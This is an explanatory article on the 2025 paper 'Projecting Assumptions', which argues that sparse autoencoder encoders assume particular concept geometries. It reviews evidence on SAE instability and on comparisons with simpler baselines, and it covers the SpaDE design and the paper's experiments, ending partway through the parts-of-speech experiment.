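# How sparse autoencoder architectures bias concept discovery: the 2025 paper "Projecting Assumptions"

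## Sparse autoencoders and the doubts about them by March 2025

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few recurring parts, and researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as a landmark or a part of speech. From 2023 onwards, SAEs became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. On 3 March 2025, Hindupur, Lubana and two colleagues at Harvard posted *Projecting Assumptions*, which argues that every SAE design assumes that concepts have a certain geometry and misses or distorts those that do not fit it. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

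"Projecting Assumptions" came at a bad time for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Four papers from January and February 2025 had reported that SAEs were unstable or did worse than much simpler techniques, and by the end of March an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had announced that it was shifting its effort away from them.

### How an SAE works

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. An activation is a vector x with d entries, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Vision models also compute activations, for patches of an image. The individual entries are hard to interpret because many neurons, the units of the network, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing.

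An SAE has one hidden layer, usually with many more units than x has entries. The first half, the encoder, computes

z = g(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per hidden unit, b is a vector of offsets, and g is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each hidden unit is a latent, and a latent is active on x when its entry in z is above zero. The second half, the decoder, turns the code z back into an approximation of the activation:

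x̂ = Dz + b′

The matrix D has one column per latent, called the latent's atom. Each atom is a fixed vector, and the decoder can only add up the atoms of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's value, plus the offset b′. For example, if only latents 12 and 40 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is twice atom 12 plus half of atom 40 plus b′.

Training adjusts both halves so as to make the following loss small over a large set of activations:

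L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the code uses more latents or larger values, and λ controls the trade-off between the two. Without some pressure toward sparsity, a network with more latents than dimensions could copy x perfectly even if none of its latents meant anything. The SAE trains on unlabeled data, so no one specifies in advance which concepts it should find.

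Designs differ mainly in g and in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Hindupur and colleagues read these differences as assumptions about the data, whereas most people treated them as engineering choices.

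### Why researchers expected latents to match concepts

The expectation rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) states this as the claim that linear subspaces of a network's representations encode concepts. In the simplest version, each concept has one direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Since any one token involves only a few of the many thousands of concepts a model represents, an activation would then be a sum of a few directions with positive weights, which is exactly the form an SAE's decoder can produce. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations from few atoms should therefore learn the concept directions as its atoms. The argument is plausible, but it does not guarantee this result, because no term in the loss measures whether an atom is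 meaningful.

In encouraging early results, researchers found latents that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, on sycophantic phrases and on Hebrew script. Some hoped for a complete inventory of what a model represents, which might let them check, for example, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025) pointed out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope depends on there being a single objective decomposition for the SAE to find.

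Researchers also had no known list of a model's true concepts to check SAEs against. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) observed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that earlier work had therefore mostly judged SAEs by proxies such as reconstruction loss. Researchers usually compared SAEs on reconstruction error and L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Of two SAEs with the same L0, the one with the lower error counted as better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a family of eight SAEs on the small language model GPT-2, and their results illustrate progress by this standard. As the number of latents rose from 768 to 98,304, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

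The larger SAE is clearly the better compressor, but that doesn't mean its latents are closer to the model's concepts. A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that on synthetic data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

### One model, many decompositions

If SAEs found the concepts that a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Latents come in no particular order, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.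 They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by atom gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

Only 42% of the latents passed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs of the Pythia type, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. A good number of these unmatched latents had clear explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. So a single training run probably misses interpretable latents that another run would have found.

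Design mattered here too, since ReLU SAEs agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. Earlier work on smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose also saw agreement fall as they added latents, though one would hope to see it rise if SAEs converged on the truth with scale. The study compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so it did not show them losing to an outside baseline.

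The same goes for the work of Leask and colleagues, who varied the size of the SAE instead of the seed. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a procedure they named stitching. The error falls if the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked and rises if it duplicates what was already there. Latents whose atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom of the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. Between the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents fell below that threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure".

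Bigger SAEs have a problem too. Leask and colleagues found that their latents can be split into smaller parts, which often make sense. They did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

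The sparsity penalty is one reason for this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own, so it needs only one. The second code is sparser and so scores better, though its units are less basic. The result shows that many latents are compounds and that SAE training favours compounds, but it does not show that every latent is one, since the meta-SAE left nearly half of the variance unexplained.

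### Contests with simpler methods

An unstable decomposition could still be useful. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to test two uses on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. In the detection task, a method has to detect whether a passage contains a concept. The score is AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it. In the steering task, a method has to make the model write about the concept while still answering an unrelated instruction fluently. Methods that work on activations do this by adding a multiple of some vector to the activations as the model writes. A language model graded the steered texts for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three grades gives a score from 0 to 2.

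| Method | A single linear direction in activation space? | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | No | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on labelled texts for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published description | Yes, for steering | 0.695 | 0.165 |
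| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | Yes, for steering | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The most prominent loss for SAEs in steering was to prompting, which means asking the model in words and is not a linear method in any useful sense. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights, is not a direction in activation space either. But SAEs also lost to a linear baseline, difference in means, at both detection and steering. This method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the resulting vector. The linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, easily beat the SAE at detection but did worse at steering.

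Much of the detection gap came from the latents' machine-written descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly conceded. When they picked the latent using labelled texts instead, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The same change did not improve steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later came close to LoRA's steering score by selecting and labelling latents with their own supervised procedure.

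Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property off a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. To probe with an SAE, they chose the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. The main baseline was logistic regression on the raw activations. The other baselines were another linear method, based on principal components, and three nonlinear ones: nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

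They expected SAEs to help most where data are poor, so they tested them with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test texts. SAEs gave no consistent gain in any of these settings, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. With plentiful data, choosing the method with the best validation score meant choosing an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance. For wrong labels and shifted texts, they compared SAE probes only with logistic regression, a linear method, and the SAE probes lost.

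For example, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version of 2023 to one published in December 2024. Newer designs did a little better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

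The Google DeepMind post came in late March, too late for Hindupur and colleagues to take into account. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a probe that detects harmful intent in requests to a chat model, even when the requests use kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into complying) that were not in the training data. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new examples. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

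The linear baseline here was close to perfect, so a flat boundary does separate harmful from harmless requests in the raw activations. Any explanation of the SAE's failure has to be consistent with this. The SAE also lost some of the information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new examples than one trained on the original activations.

Because of this and the parallel results, including those on probing and steering, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". Smith and colleagues did not call SAEs useless. They had used latents to discover that only the harmless half of an early dataset contained questions, which meant a probe could have told the halves apart by detecting questions rather than harm.

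Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, so the experiment does not test what it seems to test. The objection is reasonable, and Kantamneni and colleagues had allowed for the same possibility in their own study. One of the post's authors replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAE probes to do slightly worse, but that a gap this wide suggests the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept of the model or because the SAE is bad at learning it.

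That last uncertainty is close to the one that Hindupur and colleagues had raised three weeks earlier, citing all four of the papers then available. They asked whether an SAE uncovers all the concepts that a model uses or only those whose shape suits its encoder, rather than running another comparison against a baseline. They suggested that the answer "may explain" the instability across seeds and the weak causal control that others had reported. A related question is whether two designs that reach the same reconstruction error at the same sparsity find the same concepts.

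## The argument: each encoder assumes a geometry of concepts

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs use the same kind of decoder. If two of them reach the same reconstruction error at the same sparsity but find different concepts, the difference must come from the encoder or from how training enforces sparsity. Hindupur and colleagues focus on the encoder. They describe each encoder as a geometric operation, work out the region of activation space where a single latent can be active, and then ask what shape a concept must have to fill that region exactly.

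### Encoders as projections

Let v = Wx + b be the vector to which an encoder applies its nonlinearity g. In several designs, g simply returns the allowed code that lies nearest to v:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

The set S of allowed codes is the projection set, and it differs between architectures. For ReLU, S contains every code without negative entries. The squared distance is a sum over entries, so projecting onto S moves each entry separately to the nearest non-negative number, which is zero for any negative entry. For example, ReLU turns v = (2, 1.5, −1) into (2, 1.5, 0).

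For TopK, S contains the codes that have no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones. Setting an entry to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so the nearest allowed code keeps the k largest positive entries. With k = 1, the example becomes (2, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 3.25 from v, compared with 5 for (0, 1.5, 0).

JumpReLU is a partial exception. Hindupur and colleagues write it as a sum, ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ), where θ holds the thresholds and H is a step function that is 1 for positive entries and 0 otherwise. Each part comes from projecting a shifted vector (the step function picks the nearest corner of a hypercube), but the sum is not a projection. With a threshold of 1, for example, JumpReLU turns 0.9 into 0, even though 1.01 is also a possible output and is much closer. This matters little, because the later steps of the argument do not need g to be a projection.

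The paper then presents SAE training as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose D and the codes z to minimise Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z),

where each code z = f(x) must itself minimise F(π, W, x) over all π in S

The upper line on its own is sparse coding, an older technique that researchers first developed to model neurons in the visual cortex. Sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input, whereas an SAE has to produce the code in one pass through one layer. The lower line expresses that restriction. For ReLU and TopK, F is the squared distance ‖Wx + b − π‖².

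This formulation is weaker than it sounds, because one can write any function f this way by letting F be the squared distance between π and f(x). Calling an SAE the solution of a two-level problem therefore mostly restates that it has an encoder, which is why the paper's proof is only a few lines long. The formulation does make it easy to see that an SAE can miss a code that sparse coding would find, because there may be no W and b that produce it. Finding out which codes an SAE can't produce, and for which concepts that matters, requires looking at the regions where its latents are active.

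### Where a latent can be active

The receptive field (a term from neuroscience) of a latent is the set of activations x on which that latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, latent i is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. The points where wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the receptive field is the half-space on one side of it. The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE shifts this boundary but leaves it flat.

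Suppose a latent is monosemantic, meaning that it is active for only one concept. If it is also active on all of that concept's points, then a flat boundary separates those points from all others, so the concept is linearly separable. A ReLU SAE assumes linear separability only in the sense that the data must meet this condition for such a latent to exist. A cluster in the middle of a ring of other clusters fails the condition, since any half-plane that contains the middle cluster also contains part of the ring.

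In TopK, by contrast, whether a latent is active depends on the values of the others. Hindupur and colleagues analyse its usual form, which has no separate offset for each latent. For a particular set of k latents out of N to be active, each latent m in the set must have at least as large a value as each latent q outside it, which gives k(N − k) comparisons of the form wₘ·x ≥ w_q·x. Each comparison holds on a half-space whose boundary runs through the origin. The points that satisfy all of them form an unbounded pyramid with its tip at the origin. A latent can belong to many active sets, so its receptive field is a union of such pyramids.

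If a point x lies in one of these pyramids, then so does 100x. TopK latents can therefore tell directions apart but not lengths, and a concept can have its own latent only if it occupies its own range of directions. The paper calls this angular separability. (In practice, TopK SAEs first subtract a learned vector from x. That moves the tip of the pyramids but changes nothing else.)

TopK's second condition comes from its fixed k. Reconstructing points that spread over many dimensions generally takes more atoms than reconstructing points along a line, and a single k cannot suit both. A TopK SAE could use fewer than k latents on a simple concept, but its loss doesn't reward it for doing so, and it can never use more than k on a complicated one. This is why "Projecting Assumptions" describes TopK as assuming the same dimension for every concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of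 active latents from input to input, so unlike TopK they can handle heterogeneity (concepts of different dimension). They cannot handle curved boundaries, though TopK can handle some.

Hindupur and colleagues call the relation between encoders and data a duality because it also applies in reverse. Someone who knows how a model arranges its concepts could choose an encoder whose receptive fields have the right shape.

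### One latent per concept

The step from receptive fields to assumptions depends on the premise, implied by the word "monosemantic", that a single latent ought to match a single concept. Without that premise, the argument is much weaker. In the earlier example of a cluster in the middle of a ring, no single ReLU latent can isolate the cluster, but three half-planes can enclose it in a triangle where three particular latents are all active. The paper's appendix shows that the region belonging to a fixed set of active ReLU latents is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that can sit anywhere in the space. So the code may still contain the concept, but anyone who inspects latents one at a time will not see it.

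In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a plain-language account of the work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) state the conclusion more strongly. They write that if a concept falls outside the geometric bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it." The derivation does not support this. A half-space that contains the middle cluster gives a latent that is active on every point in that cluster, but also on other concepts.

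The premise goes back to the early hopes for SAEs, according to *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire. More recent work has moved away from it. For example, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats SAE latents as parts of a related structure rather than as isolated vectors with fixed meanings.

Separability is also necessary but not sufficient for a concept to get its own latent in a ReLU SAE. The SAE could place a boundary around a separable concept, but training rewards low error and sparsity and may well place the boundaries elsewhere. So the argument cannot explain the SAE's failure in Google DeepMind's jailbreak test, where the concept was linearly separable. At most, the argument identifies concepts that cannot have their own latent, but it does not predict which of the others will get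 one.

### Evidence that real concepts break the assumptions

Whether an encoder's geometric assumptions matter in practice depends on how models arrange their concepts, which Hindupur and colleagues concede nobody fully knows. They rely on examples from earlier work, mainly from 2024, to argue that some concepts are not linearly separable and that concepts differ in dimension.

The best-known example is a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. They called a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together, and they found that the weekday circle is probably irreducible. Interventions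 on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

This is good evidence for heterogeneity, since the days need two dimensions and many other concepts seem to need only one. It is weaker evidence against linear separability than the paper suggests. A straight line can cut off any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so each day could have its own ReLU latent. Linear separation becomes a problem only if the concept is "day of the week" as a whole, because the ring may then surround points that are not days. Engels and colleagues described their features as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later retested the days in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found that they behave more like seven separate states than like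 a continuous ring.

Engels and colleagues found the circles using SAEs, and their method also bears on the premise of one latent per concept. Reconstructing a two-dimensional feature with only two atoms would require both to be active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so they expected an SAE to learn many atoms that point in slightly different directions within the same plane. When they grouped atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time, the circles appeared, so the ordinary SAE had captured the concept but spread it over many latents.

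The stronger example of nonlinear separability comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored the token at each position at its own order of magnitude instead of in its own direction. They compared this to the layers of an onion, because any single direction cuts through several layers and the outer ones have to be peeled off before the inner ones can be read.

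They tested the idea by changing one stored token and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. In the smallest networks, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits that assumed the onion worked in 83% and 87% of cases. But the linear edits worked in 91% of cases in networks with 512 units and in 100% of cases in networks with 1,024. So nonlinear storage does happen, at least when a network is short of space. The study involved no language model and provides little evidence about how common such storage is in large ones.

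Hindupur and colleagues also claim that linear separability can fail for concepts that correspond to directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng later proved a result that supports this claim, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Suppose that an activation is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions. A linear probe for "cat" picks up the cat feature plus a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not at a right angle to the probe, and these contributions add up. If there are m features and at most k are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to decode the features grows like k log(m/k) when any decoder is allowed, but at least like (k²/log k) log(m/k) with linear probes.

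Giving the probe the form of a ReLU latent by adding an offset and an activation function barely helps. The theorem covers the worst case over all combinations of k features and does not show whether real models pack their features that tightly.

### An older impossibility result

Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument to a result about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors that generated some data (such as an object's shape, colour and position in an image) without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. Any two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same.

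If two independent factors follow bell curves of equal width, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each new axis a mix of both factors, but the cloud of points looks the same. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot tell which pair of axes is the true one. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels.

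The parallel is helpful, but the theorem does not transfer directly to SAEs. It concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, whereas an SAE's linear decoder and sparsity are already assumptions of the kind the theorem requires. The theorem therefore leaves open whether SAEs succeed, but it implies that any success depends on those assumptions being true of the model under study. Hindupur and colleagues present their contribution as spelling out the assumptions of three popular designs. They also suggest that SAE researchers follow disentanglement researchers, who next turned to weak supervision. An SAE could, for instance, use the fact that neighbouring tokens in a sentence are related.

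### Building SpaDE

To show that the duality also works in reverse, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), an SAE for concepts that have curved boundaries and different dimensions. Curved boundaries require receptive fields of flexible shape, so SpaDE makes its latents compete and uses distances to learned points instead of a linear layer. To handle concepts of different dimensions, its projection set must contain codes with any number of active latents.

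"Projecting Assumptions" uses the probability simplex, the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. With three latents, the simplex is a triangle. One latent is active at a corner, two along an edge, and all three in the interior.

Projection onto this set is called sparsemax. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced it as an alternative to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every entry and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the final entries sum to one. For v = (2, 1.5, −1), the threshold is 1.25 and the code is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

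SpaDE has a learned point wᵢ, a prototype, for each latent. Its encoder is

z = sparsemax(−βd), with dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

where β is a learned scale. An input at squared distances 0, 0.5 and 3 from three prototypes gives sparsemax the vector (0, −0.5, −3) when β = 1. This is the earlier v with 2 subtracted from each entry. Sparsemax ignores such constants, so the code is again (0.75, 0.25, 0). With β = 0.1 it would be (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), and with β = 4 it would be (1, 0, 0), so a larger scale gives sparser codes. For any given scale, an input with many prototypes at similar distances activates many latents, and an input close to only one activates few. That is how SpaDE is meant to adapt to the dimension of a concept.

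SpaDE also needs a different penalty. The usual one adds up the entries of the code, but here they always add up to one, so it would be the same for every input. Hindupur and colleagues took a replacement from Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues, in *K-Deep Simplex*, a method that represents each data point as a weighted average of nearby landmarks:

R(z) = Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖²

For each active latent, the penalty adds the latent's value times the squared distance from its prototype to the input. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Training can lower it by moving active prototypes towards the data or by shifting weight to closer ones. This builds a bias towards clustering into SpaDE. If every input used only its nearest prototype, the penalty would be the objective of k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters.

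Despite the squared distances, SpaDE is not quadratic in its input. Each squared distance ‖x − wᵢ‖² equals ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖². The first term is the same for every latent, so sparsemax ignores it, and the rest is linear in x. Writing out the threshold gives, for each latent,

zᵢ = ReLU(2β(wᵢ − w̄)·x + cᵢ)

where w̄ is the average of the active prototypes and cᵢ is an offset. Both w̄ and cᵢ depend on x only through the set of active latents. SpaDE is therefore exactly a ReLU encoder whose weights and offsets switch as the input moves from one region to another. Within each region the boundaries are flat, and a latent's receptive field is a union of flat-sided pieces that together can follow a curved outline.

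The same algebra shows that a sparsemax encoder with an ordinary linear layer and a free offset for each latent could reproduce any SpaDE encoder. The distances restrict this encoder by tying each offset to a prototype, which gives every latent a location in activation space. This locality is only relative, because the code depends on differences between distances. An input far from every prototype still gets a code that sums to one, and some latent at the edge of the data stays active however far out the input lies.

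In SpaDE, a concept is more a location than a direction, and the reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms, plus any decoder offset. Hindupur and colleagues prove that this format is no less expressive than ordinary sparse coding. After rescaling, codes that sum to one can represent the same data if a single all-zero atom is added to take up the unused weight. The proof shows that such codes exist but does not show that SpaDE's encoder will find them.

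SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the paper states this openly. If the points of two concepts lie close together, the same prototypes will serve both. The paper considers only concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb. A token in a French recipe belongs to both French and cooking, so a code that sums to one has to divide its weight between the two concepts or use a separate latent for the combination.

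## The four experiments and what they show

Hindupur and colleagues tested their argument in four settings, from artificial points in a plane to the activations of a vision model. In each, they trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE SAEs on the same data, then compared the latents with known concepts, using labels withheld from training.

| Data | Concepts | Dimensions of the data | Latents per SAE |
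|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters in a plane | 6 clusters | 2 | 128 |
| Artificial clusters of unequal dimension | 5 clusters | 128 | 512 |
| Activations of a small transformer trained on a grammar | Parts of speech | 128 | 256 |
| Activations of the vision model DINOv2 | 10 image classes | 768 | 200 |

The main measure is the F1 score of a single latent, treated as a detector of a single concept. Precision P is the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept. Recall R is the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which equals 1 only if the latent is active on all of the concept's inputs and no others. Like the theory, the measure assumes one latent per concept, so a concept that can be detected only by combining several latents gets a low score.

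### Six clusters in a plane

The first dataset has six round clusters of a million points each. Their centres are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternating between distance 1 (the inner clusters) and distance 3 (the outer clusters). A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. If the argument about receptive fields is right, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can be monosemantic for an inner cluster.

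ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster, but they stayed at or below about 0.5 on an inner cluster at every sparsity level. SpaDE reached 1 on both clusters.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much of this shortfall was unavoidable. The outer centres form an equilateral triangle whose sides are 1.5 from the origin. The inner centres are only 1 from the origin, so they lie inside the triangle. Any half-plane that contains an inner centre must also contain at least one corner of the triangle, because if all three corners were on the other side of the line, everything between them would be too. The best a latent can do is therefore to take in the inner cluster and one outer cluster. With clusters of equal size, its precision is then 1/2 and its recall is 1, so

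F1 = (2 × ½ × 1) / (½ + 1) = 2/3

If the half-plane takes in two other clusters, precision falls to 1/3 and F1 to 1/2.

The geometry rules out a perfect score but allows 2/3, and the trained SAEs did worse than that. For example, a latent scores 1/2 if its boundary runs through the origin, because the line leaves three neighbouring clusters on each side. The published curves average the five best latents, so the best one may have come closer to 2/3. Even so, part of the shortfall probably comes from where training placed the boundaries, which the theory does not cover.

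The TopK result fits the theory less well. The six clusters lie in clearly different directions, so they meet TopK's condition of angular separability, yet TopK did somewhat poorly on both inner and outer clusters. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that its latents vary in quality, since the best one captured the outer cluster quite well. They also report that TopK learned to use two latents as axes for the whole plane, which reconstructs the points well but ignores the clusters. The set-up did little to prevent this, because the smallest k they tried was 4, and two atoms at a time are enough to reach any point in a plane.

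When many latents were active, all four designs had similar reconstruction errors, though TopK's fell the most. So SAEs that score similarly on the usual measures can differ greatly in how well their latents match concepts, at least on toy data. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that plots of error against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs.

The similar errors also suggest that the ReLU SAEs still encoded the inner clusters. A decoder can put a point back near its true position only if the code contains enough information to tell which cluster the point came from. That information was spread over several latents. The interpretability company Goodfire describes its later results on curved shapes similarly, as fragmentation rather than loss.

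Hindupur and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the whole codes of different points. ReLU and JumpReLU gave similar codes to points from three different clusters, and a clustering algorithm run on these similarities merged the three. The clustering adds little, however. The researchers set the number of groups from the stable rank of the similarity matrix, a rough count of the distinct patterns in it. This was well below six for every design except SpaDE, so the algorithm could hardly have found six groups for the others.

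For SpaDE, the same algorithm split one of the six clusters in two, which the paper describes as possible overspecialisation. A perfect F1 on this dataset is also easy to reach for a design with a built-in bias towards clustering. The clusters are small compared with the gaps between them, so plain k-means with six groups should sort nearly every point correctly.

### Clusters of unequal dimension

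The second experiment tests whether a fixed k is a handicap. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters with equal total variance, spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. They measured normalised MSE, the reconstruction error on a cluster divided by the cluster's variance. An SAE that returned the cluster's centre for every point would score 1, and a score of 0.2 means the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

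TopK SAEs got below 0.2 on a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. The other three designs used more latents on clusters of higher dimension and stayed below 0.2 on nearly all clusters across the settings tried. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE used on each cluster almost equalled the cluster's dimension.

This is good evidence that TopK handles such a mixture poorly. But the rule that k must exceed the dimension partly reflects which values of k were tested. Hindupur and colleagues tried only powers of two, and each cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two. The largest cluster has dimension 126, and they tested no k between 64 and 128.

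Another calculation from outside the paper shows that the rule does not follow from the TopK encoder either. For a bell-shaped cluster in 126 dimensions, centred on the origin, one can build a TopK SAE by hand with two latents per axis, one for each direction. With k = 64, this SAE keeps the 64 largest coordinates of each point and drops the rest, which contain only about 7% of the variance. So an SAE with 252 latents, fewer than half of the 512 available, could explain about 93% of the variance with k at about half the dimension. As with the inner clusters in the plane, training fell short of what the encoder allows.

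The paper also considers it a flaw in an SAE if latents that belong to different concepts tend to be active together. In this experiment, that was common in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with many active latents, rare in sparser ones, and absent in SpaDE. The measure is hard to interpret here because the clusters' subspaces are nested, so the six dimensions of the smallest cluster are shared by all the others. A latent for one of those shared directions could reasonably be active on all five clusters.

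### Parts of speech in a small transformer

For the third experiment, Hindupur and colleagues moved to the activations of a real network whose training data they still controlled. They trained a two-layer transformer on strings from a probabilistic grammar, which starts from one symbol and keeps replacing symbols by randomly chosen rules until only words are left. The grammar, a simplified English with subject-verb-object order, comes from *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024). The SAEs take activations from midway through the network as input, and the concepts are the parts of speech.

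The parts of speech form visible clusters in a three-dimensional projection of the activations. They also seem to differ in dimension, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring the normalised error below 5%. The best SpaDE latents had an F1 score of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and the sparsity level at which they did best differed between parts of speech.

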